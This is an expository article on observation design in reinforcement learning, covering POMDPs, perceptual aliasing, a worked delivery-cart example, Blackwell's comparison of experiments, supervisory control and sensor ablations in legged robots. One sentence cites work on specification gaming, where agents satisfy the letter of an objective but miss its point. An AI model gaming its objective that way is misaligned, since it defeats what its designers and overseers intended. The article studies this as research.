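# Observation design: how what an agent can perceive limits what it can learn and what others can check

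## What an observation is, and what it means to choose one

Observation design is the choice of what information a learning agent receives about its surroundings, what form that information takes, and whether the agent receives it during training, in use, or both. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. They try actions, a number called the reward scores what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

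In *MARG*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained simulated four-legged robots to cross gaps, stepping stones and beams, varying the robots' inputs but keeping the reward the same. Robots without a map of the terrain ran fast and hit obstacles or fell into gaps, while robots without a reading of their own body velocity slowed down and stalled.

Nobody had changed what counted as good walking. Yet people who set tasks for such agents usually look to the reward first, with some reason. The thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the reward function "in great part captures the task to be accomplished", but also acknowledges that one real-world task can become several formal problems, depending partly on which inputs the designer picks.

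### State, observation and history

The *state* is everything about the world that matters for the task at a given moment, whether or not anyone perceives it. For the walking robot, it includes the shape of the ground, the angle of every joint, the friction underfoot and the weight of the load. An *observation* is the information the agent receives at one step, usually only part of the state. The *observation function* φ is the rule that turns a state s into an observation o, so o = φ(s). A *policy* is the agent's rule for turning what it has observed into actions.

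The standard model that ties these together is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six ingredients:

- S, the set of states, and A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s
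- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′

The agent's task is to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. If every observation reveals the whole state, the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next.

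Their O is a probability, whereas φ is a deterministic function, but o = φ(s) is fair shorthand as long as the state includes the sensor noise. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) writes the observation as a function of the state and a random noise term.

More importantly, φ typically maps many states to one observation. This is harmless when those states require the same action. For example, a robot that should move the same way through a green corridor and a grey one does not need to tell them apart. It is a problem when the states require different actions, which is called *aliasing*. In Murphy's example, a camera image of a door could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different move.

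An agent with a memory can infer more about its situation than its latest observation reveals. Its *history* at step t is the record of observations and actions so far, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). Kaelbling and colleagues show how a history helps, using a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent starts in one of the three identical cells and gives each a probability of one third. After it moves east and does not observe the goal, the probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, still with no goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent has a good guess that it is in cell 4, even though that cell looks the same as cells 1 and 2.

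The agent updates its probabilities using Bayes' rule. The new probability of being in s′ is proportional to O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s), where b(s) is the old probability of being in s. This product is the chance of observing o in s′ times the chance of having reached s′. The probabilities of all the states form the *belief state*, which contains all the information in the history about the agent's current state. Murphy calls computing the exact belief state and the best policy based on it "wildly intractable" in general, so working agents approximate, for instance with a short window of past observations or a neural network with memory.

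The same terms apply to software agents. In *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, Hartmann and Koller (2024) use the POMDP for agents that browse websites or query databases, with a written goal in place of the reward. In *ObsSpec* (2026), which deals with agents that call tools, each tool's output is an observation, and the history is the task description followed by every call and output.

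### The pair (φ, R)

Anyone who sets up a reinforcement learning task has to specify what the agent observes and how it is rewarded. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, call this pair the *interface*, I = (φ, R). They start from a simulator with states S, actions A, transition probabilities and a distribution of starting states, but no task. The observation function φ: S → O maps each state to the observation the agent receives, where O is the set of observations. The reward function R: S × A × S → ℝ scores each step from the state before, the action and the state after. Together they turn the simulator into a learning problem, the "induced MDP" (O, A, Tᵩ, R), where Tᵩ describes how one observation follows another.

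In *A Balanced Data Diet*, a 2026 paper on robot control, the observations for walking are the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, joint positions and velocities, the previous action, the commanded goal and a scan of nearby terrain heights. The reward combines large terms for final success and failure with smaller per-step terms for motion, posture, contacts and facing forward.

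In this definition, R takes states as its arguments, not observations, so the reward can depend on facts that φ leaves out. The definition also uses the term "MDP" loosely. If φ hides relevant information, the next observation depends on more than the current observation and action, so the process is no longer Markov from the agent's perspective. Jaswal and colleagues give their gridworld agents a recurrent memory, which partly corrects for this.

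They also define a success metric F, separate from the interface, that measures how well a trained policy performs over whole episodes, such as whether the agent reached the goal or whether the robot arm stayed within a set distance of its target. The designer's problem is then to choose φ and R together so that the trained policy scores as high as possible on F, averaged over the randomness in training. In this setup, F represents what the designer wants, and the reward R is a means of achieving it, just as φ is.

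### Content, form and timing

"Choosing the observations" can mean quite different decisions, and an experiment on one of them says little about the others.

An observation's *content* is the set of facts that reach the agent. Dong and colleagues give their robot 45 numbers about its own body and commands, plus 187 terrain heights from a patch 1.6 metres long and 1 metre wide. Removing the heights would reduce the content. An observation function φ₂ has no more content than another, φ₁, if the output of φ₂ can always be worked out from the output of φ₁. If the output of φ₁ can also always be worked out from the output of φ₂, their content is equal.

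Two observations that contain the same information may still differ in *form*, meaning how they encode it. In *Beyond Information Sufficiency*, Bhat, Suleymanova and Bellinger (2026) describe a robot arm's situation with either nine numbers based on its joints or nine based on positions in space. The information is equivalent in theory, but they argue that the choice still affects whether the arm learns. A result from the gap-crossing robot hints at the same effect. Dong and colleagues report that compressing the terrain map into 16 features with a small network worked better than feeding in the raw heights. The network's output cannot contain more information about the terrain than its input, so any gain from the compression must come from form.

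In practice, changing the form of an observation often changes its content too. The reward-specification thesis describes a common dilemma in which a preprocessed list of numbers makes learning efficient but may omit details, while images keep everything but need far more training data. Designers of software agents face a similar dilemma, since they can present the same screen as a screenshot, as HTML or as an accessibility tree (the structured outline that screen readers use).

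*Timing* is whether the agent has the information only during training or also in use. Dong and colleagues train two networks, an actor that picks the actions and a critic that estimates how well things are going. The actor learns from the critic's estimates. During training, the critic receives the robot's true velocity, which feet touch the ground, the friction, the masses of the body parts and the outside forces pushing on it, all read directly from the simulator. The actor does not receive most of this because a real robot cannot measure it, but the critic can use it because the critic is needed only in training. Information available only during training is called a *privileged observation*. Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery directly in the physical world*, compare it to the coach and video that a figure skater uses in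 practice but not in performance.

Memory makes these distinctions slightly less clear. The actor in Dong and colleagues' robot receives a body velocity that no sensor measures directly. A separate network estimates it, along with foot contact, from the current and recent readings of the robot's sensors. The actor receives the current readings and its own previous action but no earlier readings, so it relies largely on these estimates for information about what the sensors registered a moment ago. Removing body velocity from the actor's inputs therefore removes some of its memory as well as its velocity estimate.

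### Who else is observing

The agent, the process that computes its reward, and the *overseer* all need information. The overseer is the person who judges, corrects or approves what the agent does. Each of the three has its own view of the state, and these views may not match.

In the gap-crossing project, the reward uses information that the actor doesn't receive. It includes a penalty whenever the sideways force on a foot exceeds four times the vertical force, a sign that the robot has stubbed it against an edge. The simulator supplies those forces to the reward but not to the actor. Another penalty checks nine points around each foot for drops of more than 20 centimetres. The reward for keeping to the commanded speed uses the true velocity, while the actor works from an estimate. Outdoors there is no simulator, so this scoring is no longer available. A person walking alongside can see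 whether the robot falls, but can't see the terrain map it is acting on unless someone has put it on a screen.

Mismatches between these views cause different problems. An agent whose reward depends on facts it cannot perceive may still learn which actions earn the most reward on average, but it cannot adjust to those facts in a particular case. A reward process without access to some fact gives the same score to outcomes that differ only in that fact, even when the designer cares about the difference. The forum post *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* argues against one such arrangement, in which the reward is a function of the agent's own observations, and says the problem goes away when the environment is fully observable. An overseer who sees too little may be unable to tell a sensible action from a lucky one. When people's ratings supply the reward, the overseer and the reward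 process share one view and therefore the same blind spots.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim is that observations limit what an agent can do. If two situations produce the same history, a policy must give the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, in both, whatever the reward. This is close to a point of logic, so experiments won't refute it, but they can show how often the limit matters in practice.

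In *DeLF*, Afshar and Li (2024) call an observation space *sufficient* for a task if it leads to successful learning "given all other components designed properly", and *necessary* if it is sufficient and removing any one element makes learning fail. Because of that proviso, a robot's failure without a map doesn't by itself show that its observations were insufficient. The reward, the algorithm or the training terrain may not have suited a robot without a map. Dong and colleagues found success rates near zero over 50 trials without the map, which is relatively strong evidence that the robot needs it. But they varied the foothold rewards only on robots with the full set of inputs. Their training runs also ended as soon as a foot dropped more than 20 centimetres, which gave a robot without a map little chance to learn to feel for the edge.

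Good evidence for the weak form would be a behaviour that disappears when an input is removed and does not return with a better reward, longer training or a memory. The weak form would matter less in practice if agents could compensate by inferring the missing fact from their history, moving to discover it, or following a fixed routine that doesn't need it. Cases where an agent does better with less input would count against the cruder idea, often held alongside the weak form, that more information is always safer.

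The strong form of the claim is that observation design is part of specifying the task and, separately, that it is neglected. In *Specification gaming*, a paper about agents that satisfy the letter of an objective but miss its point, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use "task specification" in a deliberately broad sense. They name reward design, the training environment and auxiliary rewards, but not observations.

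The gap-crossing robots do not settle whether they should have. The robots with missing inputs earned less reward than the others, so they were failing at the task as specified, which looks like a limit on ability. The strong form needs cases in which φ determines *which* behaviour an agent learns. For example, two agents with different inputs might score equally well in training and then act differently when conditions change. If changing φ only ever made learning slower or the final score lower, observation design would more naturally count as engineering. Jaswal and colleagues' definition makes this partly a question of wording, since a designer who cares about F has to get both φ and R right whatever the label.

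Jaswal and colleagues say that automatic interface discovery has had less attention than reward design, and Bhat and colleagues call observation design "fundamental yet under-specified". Afshar and Li describe practitioners changing representations by trial and error until an agent learns. One reason for the neglect may be that people tend not to study a choice they don't think they have. MathWorks' documentation page *Define Observation and Reward Signals in Custom Environments* says that the physical system and its available sensors may largely determine the observations, whereas the designer usually has more freedom with the reward.

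Researchers have not completely neglected observations, though. The 1996 *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* already lists "incomplete perception", "perceptual aliasing" and "hidden state" as names for the problem of an agent not perceiving the full state. In *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a human designer revises the observation space during learning, looking for the smallest one that still allows the best policy. It is also not obvious that reward design gets more attention. The forum post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* complains that research focuses overwhelmingly on how rewards update a model, and hardly at all on what the reward function should be. People may still study and automate the choice of reward function R more than the choice of observation function φ. A count of published work would test this better than remarks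 in the introductions to papers, because researchers have every reason to find their own subject overlooked.

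## Which behaviours an agent's observations make possible

φ can give many states the same observation. An agent without a memory chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its policy has the form π(s) = g(φ(s)), or π = g∘φ, where g is a rule that maps observations to actions. A behaviour is therefore available to the agent only if it takes the same action in all states that share an observation.

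This condition does not depend on the reward. The reward ranks the available behaviours, and training searches among them (often without finding the best), but neither can make another behaviour available. With ten states and two actions, an agent could assign an action to every state in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If φ produces only three different observations, only 2³ = 8 of these are available.

An agent with a memory cannot tell apart sequences of events that leave it with the same history of observations. An overseer likewise cannot tell apart situations that look the same to it, which limits what the overseer can check.

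### A cart that measures only distance

Suppose a delivery cart meets an obstacle and must either drive on or stop. One obstacle in ten is a person and the rest are empty cartons. Driving on gives a reward of -100 if the obstacle is a person and 0 if it is a carton. Stopping gives a reward of -1 for a carton, because of the delay, and 0 for a person. The designer wants the cart to stop for people and drive through cartons, which gives an average reward of 0.

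The cart's only sensor measures distance, so it gives the same reading for a person two metres away as for a carton at the same distance. Of the four possible behaviours, the cart can therefore only always drive on, with an average penalty of 0.1 × 100 = 10, or always stop, with an average penalty of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A well-trained cart therefore stops for everything. Choosing between the two at random doesn't help, because the average penalty of any mixture lies between 0.9 and 10.

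No penalty for hitting a person produces the intended behaviour, though a designer whose cart keeps stopping for cartons might decide that the penalty is too harsh. With a penalty of x, always driving loses 0.1x on average and always stopping loses 0.9, so the two are equal at x = 9. The best policy is to stop for everything when x is above 9 and to drive into everything when it is below 9.

Adding a heat sensor that is right 90% of the time, for both people and cartons, doesn't change the best policy, which is to always stop. A cart that acted on the sensor would fail to stop for a tenth of the people, for an average loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, and would stop for a tenth of the cartons, for an average loss of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The total, 1.09, is more than the loss from always stopping. Even after a cold reading, there is a 1.2% chance that the obstacle is a person, so the average loss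 is 1.22 for driving on and 0.99 for stopping. The sensor becomes useful when its accuracy exceeds about 91.7%. At 99%, acting on it reduces the average loss to 0.109.

| Behaviour | Cost if a person | Cost if a carton | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Always stop | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Act on the 90% sensor | 10 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| Act on the 99% sensor | 1 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
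| Intended behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the 90% sensor, acting on the sensor now scores best for any penalty between 1 and 81. If the designer lowered the penalty from 100 to 50, the cart would start driving through most cartons and stopping for most people, which looks much more like what the designer wanted. But it would also hit a person in one of every hundred encounters, and under the original penalty of 100 it would score worse than a cart that always stops.

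### When one source of information beats another

The 99% sensor is at least as good as the 90% sensor whatever the costs are, because a cart with the better sensor can always imitate a cart with the worse one by flipping about 9% of its readings at random. Statisticians call this *garbling*, which means scrambling a source's output without looking at the true state again.

The converse is also true, and much harder to prove. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states that one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem if and only if the other is a garbling of it. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one source more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, it lets a decision-maker attain every combination of costs across the states that the other does. For the cart, the costs in each state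 are the two middle columns of the table. With distance alone, the cart can attain only mixtures of (100, 0) and (0, 1). A mixture that costs 10 for people costs 0.9 for cartons, whereas the 90% sensor achieves 10 and 0.1.

The 1951 paper proved that this matches garbling when there are two possible states, as with the cart, and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for sources with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without this restriction.

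Leaving out part of an observation, or merging two readings into one, is a garbling, so it can never improve the best achievable result. But the richer observation may be no better for the task at hand, as with the 90% sensor. The theorem also assumes a decision-maker who makes the best use of its observations. A learning agent may not, so it may do worse with more input.

In most pairs of sources, neither is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the task. For example, one heat sensor might never miss a person but read hot for a tenth of cartons, while another never reads hot for a carton but misses a tenth of people. The expected loss from acting on the first sensor is 0.09. For the second it is 1, so the cart should ignore that sensor and keep stopping. If the penalty for missing a person were small and the penalty for stopping for a carton were large, the ranking would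 reverse. Rauh and colleagues give a similar pair of sources, where each transmits one state perfectly and the other with 10% noise, and the expected payoffs are 1.4 and 1.45.

A sensor that carries more information about the world can still be less useful to an agent, as an example from Rauh and colleagues shows. The world is in state 0, 1 or 2. The agent earns 1 for choosing action 0 in state 1 or action 1 in state 2, and its action in state 0 doesn't affect its reward. It can observe either signal X₁ or signal X₂. X₂ carries about 0.66 bits of information about the state and X₁ about 0.31, yet the best policy earns 3/8 on average with X₂ and 1/2 with X₁. Much of the information in X₂ is about whether the world is in state 0, which doesn't help the agent choose an action. In state 1, the best policy picks the right action two thirds of the time with X₁, but only one third of the time with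 X₂ if it breaks ties in favour of state 2.

### What memory can and cannot recover

There is no upper limit on how much reward an agent without memory can lose to aliasing, according to Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. Their smallest example has two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while B earns −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, A and B swap roles.

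Take R = 1, and let each reward count for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier. The totals are then:

- 10 for an agent that can tell the states apart, since it earns 1 at every step
- −8 at best for an agent that always takes the same action, since it earns 1 once and then −1 forever
- 0 on average for an agent that tosses a coin at every step
- 8 at worst for an agent that alternates between A and B, since it may lose 1 on the first step but earns 1 on every step after that

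Multiplying R by a thousand multiplies all the gaps by a thousand, so a designer can't assume that a little aliasing will do only a little damage. Choosing actions by coin toss helps here, unlike in the cart example, because an agent that always takes the same action gets stuck in the state where that action loses.

Alternating works even better, and the agent needs no sensor, only a memory of its last action. After the first step, its actions determine which state it is in, so it can keep track of the state without observing it. The corridor example from Kaelbling and colleagues works similarly, except that the agent tracks the probability of being in each state instead of knowing its state for certain.

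Aliasing can also make an agent misjudge situations that it can tell apart. Singh and colleagues analyse TD(0), a learning rule that estimates the value of an observation from the next reward and the estimated value of the next observation. In their example, two observations that the agent can tell apart both lead to a third, ambiguous one, with no reward on the way. One of the two reliably leads on to a reward of 2, and the other doesn't. TD(0) still gives them the same value, because the next reward and the next observation are the same for both.

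These are constructed worst cases. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies "can actually perform fairly well" in many partially observable problems, although finding the best one is NP-hard (no known method is guaranteed to do it in polynomial time).

*Learning to Observe with Reinforcement Learning* (Koseoglu, Kunduracioglu and Özçelikkale, 2021) shows that an agent can sometimes do without many of its observations. At each step, the agents chose between taking a fresh reading, at a penalty, and reusing the last one. In a simulation of a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, they skipped about half the readings and still scored 94, the same as agents that received every reading. On two balancing tasks they did slightly worse (472 against 494, and −170 against −152). Koseoglu and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out where the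 car is from the last reading and its own action, because the simulation has no noise. They also suspect that the simulator provides readings more often than the task needs. The second explanation seems more likely to me to account for most of the result, because between readings the agents' only input was the old reading, not their own past actions.

A longer record of distances doesn't help the cart if people stand still, because a motionless person and a carton produce the same sequence. If people shift about and cartons don't, a cart that remembers the sequence can tell them apart. Memory can also make the 90% heat sensor useful. If its errors are independent and a second reading carries no penalty, driving on only after two cold readings lowers the average penalty to 0.271. If a thick coat causes both errors, the second reading doesn't help.

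Memory removes aliasing between two situations when they produce different sequences of observations before the agent has to act. Sometimes the agent can cause the difference, for instance by sounding a horn and checking whether an obstacle moves. Memory cannot help if, whatever the agent does, both situations would produce the same observations with the same probabilities.

### Specifications that no supervisor can enforce

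Control engineers arrived at the condition π = g∘φ independently, while studying systems such as factories and railways. They describe each system by the sequences of events it can produce. A *supervisor* watches the events and can block some, for example by holding a light at red, but not others, such as a machine breaking down. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham (1989) model the supervisor's limited view as a function P that erases some events and makes others look alike. If w is the true sequence of events so far, the supervisor's decision f(w) must equal g(P(w)) for some rule g.

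A specification, in this field, is a set of permitted sequences. Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, worked out when a supervisor can enforce one exactly, so that the system can still produce every permitted sequence and never produces a forbidden one. The specification has to meet two conditions:

- It must be *controllable*: no event that the supervisor is unable to block ever turns a permitted sequence into a forbidden one.
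- It must be *observable*: if two permitted sequences look the same to the supervisor, no possible next event is permitted after one and forbidden after the other.

The cart's intended behaviour fails the second condition because the cart may drive on after approaching a carton but not after approaching a person, and its distance readings are the same in both cases. A cart that always stops obeys the rule against hitting people, but it enforces a stricter specification than the designer wrote, one that also forbids driving through cartons.

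A designer in this position has to settle for something stricter, and there may be no best choice. Suppose a gate can open out of the supervisor's sight, and a train must not leave once the gate is open. The supervisor can lock the gate and let the train leave, or let the gate open and hold the train. It can't allow both, because it would not know whether the gate had opened. Neither arrangement permits everything that the other does. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, describe this lack of a best choice as the reason observability has proved intractable for practical design. Engineers have responded with stronger conditions that guarantee a single best solution. The oldest, *normality*, allows the supervisor to block only events that it can see, and sometimes leaves no solution even though an observable one exists.

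Ramadge and Wonham describe two vehicles on a one-way track of four sections, where the vehicles must never share a section and one kind of crossing goes undetected. Describing all the collision-free behaviour takes 30 states and 40 transitions, while describing the behaviour their supervisor allows takes 26 states and 32 transitions. The second vehicle must wait at the station until the first has reached the last section, although some of this restriction may be due to movements that the lights can't stop.

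*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) poses a similar problem for learning agents that see only certain features of the state and must avoid "aversive signals" forever. Whether any policy succeeds depends on both the features and what produces a signal. For example, a cart that senses only distance can succeed by always stopping if the signal comes only from hitting a person, but not if stopping for a carton also produces one.

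### The best score that a sensor allows

Designers often want to know how much a better sensor would help, or how few distinctions an agent needs. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) formalise this problem in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) restates it as deciding, for a given MDP, budget B and threshold τ, whether some observation function with at most B different observations keeps the lowest achievable expected cost at or below τ. For the cart, the lowest expected cost is 0.9 with one observation and 0 with two, so with τ = 0.5 the answer is no for B = 1 and yes for B = 2.

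Konsta and colleagues show that the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can take any task and return the cheapest adequate set of observations for an agent with unlimited memory. Designers can still solve particular cases, and the problem becomes decidable if the agent has no memory.

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, take the sensor as given and calculate a ceiling on the expected reward. The ceiling applies to every policy that uses the sensor, whatever the neural network, training method or computing power behind it. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, it depends on two quantities. One is R⊥, the best expected reward from an action chosen blind. The other is I, the amount of information that the sensor provides about the state. The ceiling is the largest p for which

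D(p ‖ R⊥) ≤ I,

where D measures how far apart two coins are if one lands heads with probability p and the other with probability R⊥. (The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the result holds for a wider family.) A sensor with no information leaves the ceiling at R⊥, and more information lets it rise. For tasks with several steps, the authors apply the bound backwards from the last step.

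In one simulated test, a robot faces six randomly placed obstacles, takes one reading from a depth sensor and chooses one of ten paths. With a sensor that measures distance along five rays, no policy can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time (a bound that holds with 95% confidence). A trained neural network with fifty rays managed about 86%, which no amount of training could achieve with five rays.

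Majumdar and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than an ordinary sensor ablation. Dong and colleagues' robots failed without a terrain map, but a different reward or algorithm might have let them succeed. Majumdar and colleagues rule out that possibility, at least for this robot on these ten paths, provided the model of the sensor's noise is accurate.

Another of their examples shows how little sensing some tasks need. A robot starts somewhere in a row of five cells, with a goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. Although the states are aliased, going left, right and right again takes the robot to the goal from any safe starting cell. This fixed sequence earns 3.425 on average, and the upper bound for a sensor that gives random readings is 3.5, so the robot loses very little by ignoring such a sensor.

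A low ceiling proves that a sensor is inadequate, but a worthless sensor can also have a high ceiling. If the cart's costs are rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1, always stopping earns 0.991. The information in the 90% heat sensor is enough to raise the ceiling to 1, even though the sensor is worthless for this task.

### When the reward is the limit

Other tasks are out of reach because the reward cannot convey them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always convey a given task with a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current step. In one task, an agent should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. No Markov reward based on position makes exactly those two policies better than all the others, because whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going.

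In their *Extended Abstract*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) reduce the problem to two states and two actions. The agent should take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. If both pairings are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is optimal too.

They also mention the task "always move the same direction". An agent can keep going east, or keep going north, without any observations, so the limit comes entirely from the reward and not from φ. The designer can't use the reward to accept all four directions equally and rule out everything else. This limit is fairly mild, because a designer who would be happy with any one direction can reward moves to the east.

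Abel and colleagues provide an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. When they ran it on randomly chosen tasks in small environments, nearly every setting included some tasks that no Markov reward could express. They suggest that a negative result can mean that the state leaves out information the reward needs. For example, adding the agent's last direction to the state would let the reward penalise turning.

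The reward can also lack information when it is calculated from the agent's own observations. If the cart's designer bases the penalty on the distance reading, hitting a person incurs the same penalty as hitting a carton. A perfect heat sensor would then make the intended behaviour possible, but the cart would earn no more reward for it unless the penalty also distinguished people from cartons.

The forum post that argues against rewarding agents for what they observe describes a wise judge who rates every image from an agent's camera. Even this judge could not fairly rate a completely black image without knowing what else was going on. The same reward may also work in one environment and fail in another. Rewarding an agent for seeing blue might lead it to gather blue blocks, but if it has access to blue paint, it might use that instead. The designer then has to consider every way the agent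 could produce a high-scoring view. Scoring whole sequences of observations makes this easier, since a sequence may show the agent painting even if the final image doesn't.

### Are sensors part of the specification?

An engineer could accept all of this and still say that sensors belong to the implementation. The cart's specification is its table of costs, which doesn't include sensors. A cart with a camera and a cart with only a distance sensor have the same job, even if one does it badly. The theory seems to support this view, since Lin and Wonham define the permitted sequences separately from what the supervisor sees, and Majumdar and colleagues define the task by its reward and evaluate the sensor against it. Keeping the two apart also lets the designer change a sensor without rewriting the goal.

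A learning agent receives the learning problem that φ and R create together, not the designer's goal, which is why Jaswal and colleagues treat φ and R as a pair. Always stopping is the correct solution to the distance-only cart's learning problem, so more training won't change it. A designer who assumes that the specification lies entirely in the reward will try to fix the behaviour by adjusting the penalty, but a penalty below 9 produces a cart that drives into people. In supervisory control, too, a specification may be impossible to enforce with one set of sensors and easy with another, so whether it is reasonable depends on what the supervisor can observe.

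This reply doesn't fully establish the strong form of the claim. Like the gap-crossing robots with missing inputs, the distance-only cart scores worse, so it may also lack an ability. The objection is also right that the measure of success, F, should not depend on the sensors. If the designer judged the cart only against what a distance sensor allows, always stopping would look perfect, and the gap between 0.9 and 0 that justifies buying a heat sensor would disappear.

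## What happens when robots lose a sensor

The delivery cart could not learn to tell people from cartons under any reward, because its only sensor gave the same reading for both. Most robots have many sensors with overlapping readings, so losing one may reduce performance a lot, a little or not at all. Roboticists test this with a *sensor ablation*, in which they remove an input and compare agents trained or run with and without it. The size of the effect they find depends partly on how they measure it.

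### Three ways to measure what an input is worth

The most direct method is to retrain the robot without the input and keep everything else the same. The new agent can learn to use its other inputs instead, or to do the task another way, so retraining measures what the input adds to the rest. But this takes a lot of computation. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the randomness in training) can end with quite different scores, so each set of inputs needs several runs, and nine inputs have 512 possible subsets. As with the gap-crossing robots, failure after retraining doesn't prove that the behaviour is impossible without the input.

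Scrambling an input takes less work. The experimenter feeds a trained policy random values in place of one input and measures how far its score falls. Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, use a version of this test to discard useless inputs while searching for good observation spaces. They first train a policy with dropout, which blanks out inputs at random during training so that the policy doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Then they replace each input in turn with a random value from its usual range, and divide the change in score by the original score.

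A large drop in performance shows that this policy relies on the input, but another policy might manage without it. Random values can also produce combinations of readings that never occur in practice, such as a robot lying on its back with all four feet on the ground. A policy may then fail because its inputs make no sense, not because it lacks information.

Saliency methods measure how strongly the policy's actions respond to each input. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, use one called *integrated gradients*. It starts from a baseline at which every input is zero and moves in 25 equal steps to the robot's actual readings. At each step it takes the slope of an action with respect to the input, meaning how much the action would change for a small change in that input. It averages the 25 slopes and multiplies the average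 by the distance between the input's baseline and its actual value. Finally, it drops the sign and adds up the results for all the robot's actions. For input i, this gives

Gᵢ = Σⱼ | (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) · (1/25) Σₖ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ |

where Fⱼ is the j-th action, xᵢ is the reading, x̂ᵢ is the baseline, and the k-th slope is the one k/25 of the way from the baseline to the reading.

To turn these scores into a ranking, Yu and colleagues subtract the overall average from each score and set anything below zero to zero. They then add up the results over the whole movement, average them within each type of input, and convert them to percentages. The subtraction makes strong inputs look stronger. For example, two inputs with scores of 3 and 1 have shares of 75% and 25%, but after subtracting the average of 2, their shares are 100% and 0%.

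Saliency needs only one trained policy, but that policy must already work. It measures how much an input affects the robot's actions, not whether the robot succeeds, so an input can score highly even if it only causes small movements that don't affect the task.

The methods can give different results for the same sensor. Suppose a robot has two identical tilt sensors and corrects its balance using the average of their readings. Saliency rates the two sensors as equally important. Scrambling either one makes half of every correction random, which may well topple the robot. Retraining the robot without one of them does not hurt its balance, because the other carries the same information. If the policy used only the first sensor, saliency and scrambling would rate that sensor as vital and the second as worthless, but retraining would still show that the robot could do without either one. Retraining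 gives the most relevant answer for a designer deciding which sensors to buy.

### Inputs that a robot can do without

Yu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to get up after a fall, to trot and to bound. It received nine types of feedback, 64 numbers in all: its body position, the direction of gravity (which indicates the body's tilt), linear velocity, angular velocity, joint positions, joint velocities, joint torques, foot positions and foot contact with the ground. Joint positions, the direction of gravity, linear velocity and angular velocity together accounted for about 80% of the total importance by the saliency measure.

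They then retrained the robot on these key inputs alone. It received only joint positions and the direction of gravity for getting up, those two plus linear velocity for trotting, and all four types for bounding. Averaged over five measures, including speed, body height and joint torque, the reduced policies reached 94.7% of the performance of policies with every input for getting up, 99.1% for trotting and 93.7% for bounding. The robot also learned two further gaits, pacing and galloping, using only the same four types.

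The discarded inputs probably added little because the remaining ones already contained much of the same information. For instance, the joint angles and the tilt of the body determine the positions of the feet. In the getting-up task, the key inputs correlated to some degree with all the others.

The comparison has a flaw, however. The policies with every input started each training episode in a random pose, while those with only the key inputs started from poses that Yu and colleagues had picked to help the robot explore. Better starting poses may have made up for some of the missing information, so these percentages could understate how much dropping the other inputs hurts performance.

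Yu and colleagues acknowledge that foot contact may have seemed unimportant because, for trotting and bounding, the robot also received a clock signal that runs from 0 to 100% over each stride. On firm, fairly even ground, the robot can use this clock to predict which feet are down. Without the clock, it did not learn a cyclic gait. When Yu and colleagues included the clock in the saliency analysis, it accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any type of feedback. Its influence peaked around the moments when feet touched down or lifted off.

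The clock can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and Ha had found much the same in robots without one. Their benchmark used four standard simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, and making a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a two-legged "half-cheetah" move forward. They changed only the observations and trained each version with ten random seeds. Adding on/off contact signals to the robots' basic sensors made little difference, apart from a small gain for the half-cheetah. But these robots also moved on flat ground. On terrain with gaps and stepping stones, where a foot may come down on nothing, Dong and colleagues rank foot contact as the third most important input, after the terrain map and body velocity.

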